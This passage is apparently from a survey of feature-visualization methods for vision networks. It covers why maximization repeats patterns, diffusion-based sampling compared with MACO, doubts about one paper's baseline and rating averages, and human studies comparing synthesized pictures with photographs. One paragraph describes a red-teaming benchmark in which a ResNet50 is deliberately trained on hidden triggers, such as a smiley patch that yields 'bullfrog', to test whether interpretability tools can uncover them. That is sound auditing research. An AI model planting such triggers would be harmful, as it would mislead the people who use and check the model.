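so every position contributes separately. A second dog's head in an empty corner raises the score about as much as the first one did. Scaled Fourier coefficients don't change this, since they leave every image's score alone. MACO makes regular repetition harder by fixing the autocorrelation, but it allows irregularly scattered copies. A parameterization that excludes more images could prevent repetition, for example by painting a small solid object with room for only one head.

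The experiments don't show that maximization alone causes the repetition, though. DeepInversion also maximizes a class score, and Görgün and colleagues found less repetition in its pictures than in MACO's, so adding a term that keeps activations realistic may be enough to reduce it. The crops could also produce repetition. If every quarter-width crop is scored on how much it looks like a dog, the picture has room for about 16 dogs. VITAL used small shifts instead of these crops, so its comparison with MACO changed the transformations as well as the objective and the use of photographs. Running the Fourier recipe with only small shifts and counting the copies would show how much the crops contribute.

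Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that how a program combines activations across positions also matters. Scoring an image by 0.3 times the strongest activation plus 0.7 times the average of the positive ones gave less repetitive texture than using the strongest activation alone. The formula above suggests the opposite, because an average rewards extra copies and a maximum doesn't. The objective evidently affects repetition, but counting copies probably doesn't fully explain why.

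They also object more generally to maximization, because in a space with many dimensions the most probable point can look nothing like a typical one. If each of the 150,528 colour values of a 224-pixel image is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, the most probable image is flat grey, a vector of length zero. Yet almost every image drawn is static with a length near $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$. By the same reasoning, the image with the highest activation may be unlike anything that normally excites the unit, even if a penalty describes natural images well. Reweighting the steps doesn't avoid this problem, though a run that stops early may never get close to the maximum.

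### Sampled images and a doubtful baseline

Zhou and colleagues therefore draw samples instead of looking for a maximum. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of a unit. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they want the one closest to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

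where $\beta$ grows with the required activation. At $\beta = 0$, the samples are ordinary natural images. In practice, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet takes the place of $p$, and the unit's gradient steers it at each step as it generates an image.

They tested this method, EnergyDPS, on 100 features they had extracted from the vision model DINOv3 with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for what they call MACO. EnergyDPS scored higher on two automatic measures of image quality, 0.58 against 0.42 on one and 6.8 against 4.5 on the other.

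The baseline may not have been MACO as its inventors defined it. The paper cites the right source, but its appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes optimizing pixels directly under simple transformations. MACO stands for magnitude constrained optimization, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) correctly describes it as optimizing only the phases. Zhou and colleagues may have run the right code and described it wrongly, or tested something close to the pixel basis. Anyone with the pictures could check by computing their Fourier magnitudes, which should be nearly the same across pictures if MACO produced them. Until someone does, the comparison shows little about phase-only optimization.

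The image-quality scores also depend heavily on the diffusion model. With a model trained only on faces, EnergyDPS still scored 0.48 and 6.7, better than the baseline on both measures. Such a model is poorly suited to depicting 100 varied features, so these scores mainly measure how well the generator produces images.

Zhou and colleagues also asked four people and two AI models to rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four pictures showed a common concept. The raters didn't know which method had made the pictures. They report average human ratings of 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for the baseline, but these figures match the ratings of the first three people only. With the fourth included, the averages are 2.88 and 2.02, so EnergyDPS still scores higher. The human raters disagreed widely about the baseline. One gave it an average of 1.02 and another 2.77, which was close to that person's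 2.90 for EnergyDPS.

### Fourier pictures against photographs

Two earlier human studies compared synthesized pictures with a simpler alternative, the photographs that most activate a unit. Both used GoogLeNet and the method from *Feature Visualization*, which includes the Fourier basis and decorrelated colour.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that strongly inhibited it, using either synthesized pictures or photographs. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel. In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without any examples.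 They answered 3.7 seconds faster, on average, with photographs than with synthesized pictures. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other channels, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels chosen for their clear pictures gave slightly but not significantly better results than random ones.

The new images in this test were also photographs, taken from the same extremes as the example photographs. That gives the example photographs an advantage, although Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how networks treat natural images. The test also didn't require anyone to separate a feature from its usual surroundings, such as a bird from its branch, which is supposed to be the strength of synthesized pictures.

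Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that ability on 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using an earlier version of the task with partly covered photographs. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthesized pictures and 60% with no examples. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesized pictures, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have been right 63% of the time. The synthesized pictures helped a little, but no more than the photographs.

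The two studies show that one well-known recipe did no better than photographs. Neither tested the pixel basis or any other parameterization, so they don't show whether the recipe's choice of variables helped or hurt. The later study with 174 people compared MACO with the Fourier recipe, but only on class units.

### Choosing a method because its pictures look good

Borowski and colleagues also describe a more basic worry. Plain gradient ascent produces noise, so people add whatever makes the pictures readable. But the network may respond to patterns that people can't perceive, as adversarial examples suggest. A method that removes those patterns would show researchers what they expect to see, and they might keep using it for that reason.

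Some published choices fit this description, including Bladon and Bent's advice to pick examples by inspection. Görgün and colleagues can weight VITAL's activations by their relevance to the unit. With this weighting, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and its spores, which they took to be all that the network used. Without it, the picture showed the whole mushroom. They call this a trade-off between being easy to understand and being faithful to the network's reasoning, and they leave the weighting out of their main class pictures.

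The objection is weaker for a clean picture that excites the unit strongly, because the activation is a fact about the network however the researcher found the picture. In the Lucid tutorial, the Fourier picture scored higher than the pixel one. A clean picture shows one pattern that is enough to excite the unit, but it doesn't show that the unit doesn't respond to other patterns, including unreadable ones. Choosing by appearance can mislead here, because a researcher who discards every speckled result can't learn how often speckle excites the unit.

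The usual reply is that an interpretation can be tested. If a picture suggests that a unit detects wheels, new photographs with wheels should excite it, and covering the wheels should reduce its activation. The human studies test this reply in part, since participants had to predict activations for images they hadn't seen. With Fourier pictures, their accuracy ranged from 82% on very different photographs to 68% on the harder covering task. For models of the brain, researchers have gone further and shown optimized pictures to people in a scanner, with partial success.

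Another approach is to train known flaws into a network and test whether the pictures reveal them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a ResNet50 to make 12 mistakes, such as labelling any image with a smiley patch a bullfrog or any image containing a fork a cicada. They then measured how well synthesized pictures helped people discover the triggers. They tested Fourier and CPPN pictures, both for the wrongly predicted class and for ten inner neurons that contribute to it. The best existing method instead optimized patches through an image generator and pasted them into other images. Because the researchers knew the true triggers, a picture couldn't succeed just by looking plausible. But planted triggers are unusually strong associations, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a complete measure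 of a method's value.

None of these tests answers the objection for parameterizations. To do that, researchers would need to make pictures of the same inner units with several parameterizations, use the same transformations and number of steps for all of them, and select the pictures at random. People would write down what they think each unit detects before seeing any activations, and the researchers would then check those predictions on new photographs. The 42-person study in *VITAL* comes closest, because its Fourier and MACO pictures used the same crops and noise, but it covered only nine inner neurons, far too few to distinguish between the two parameterizations.
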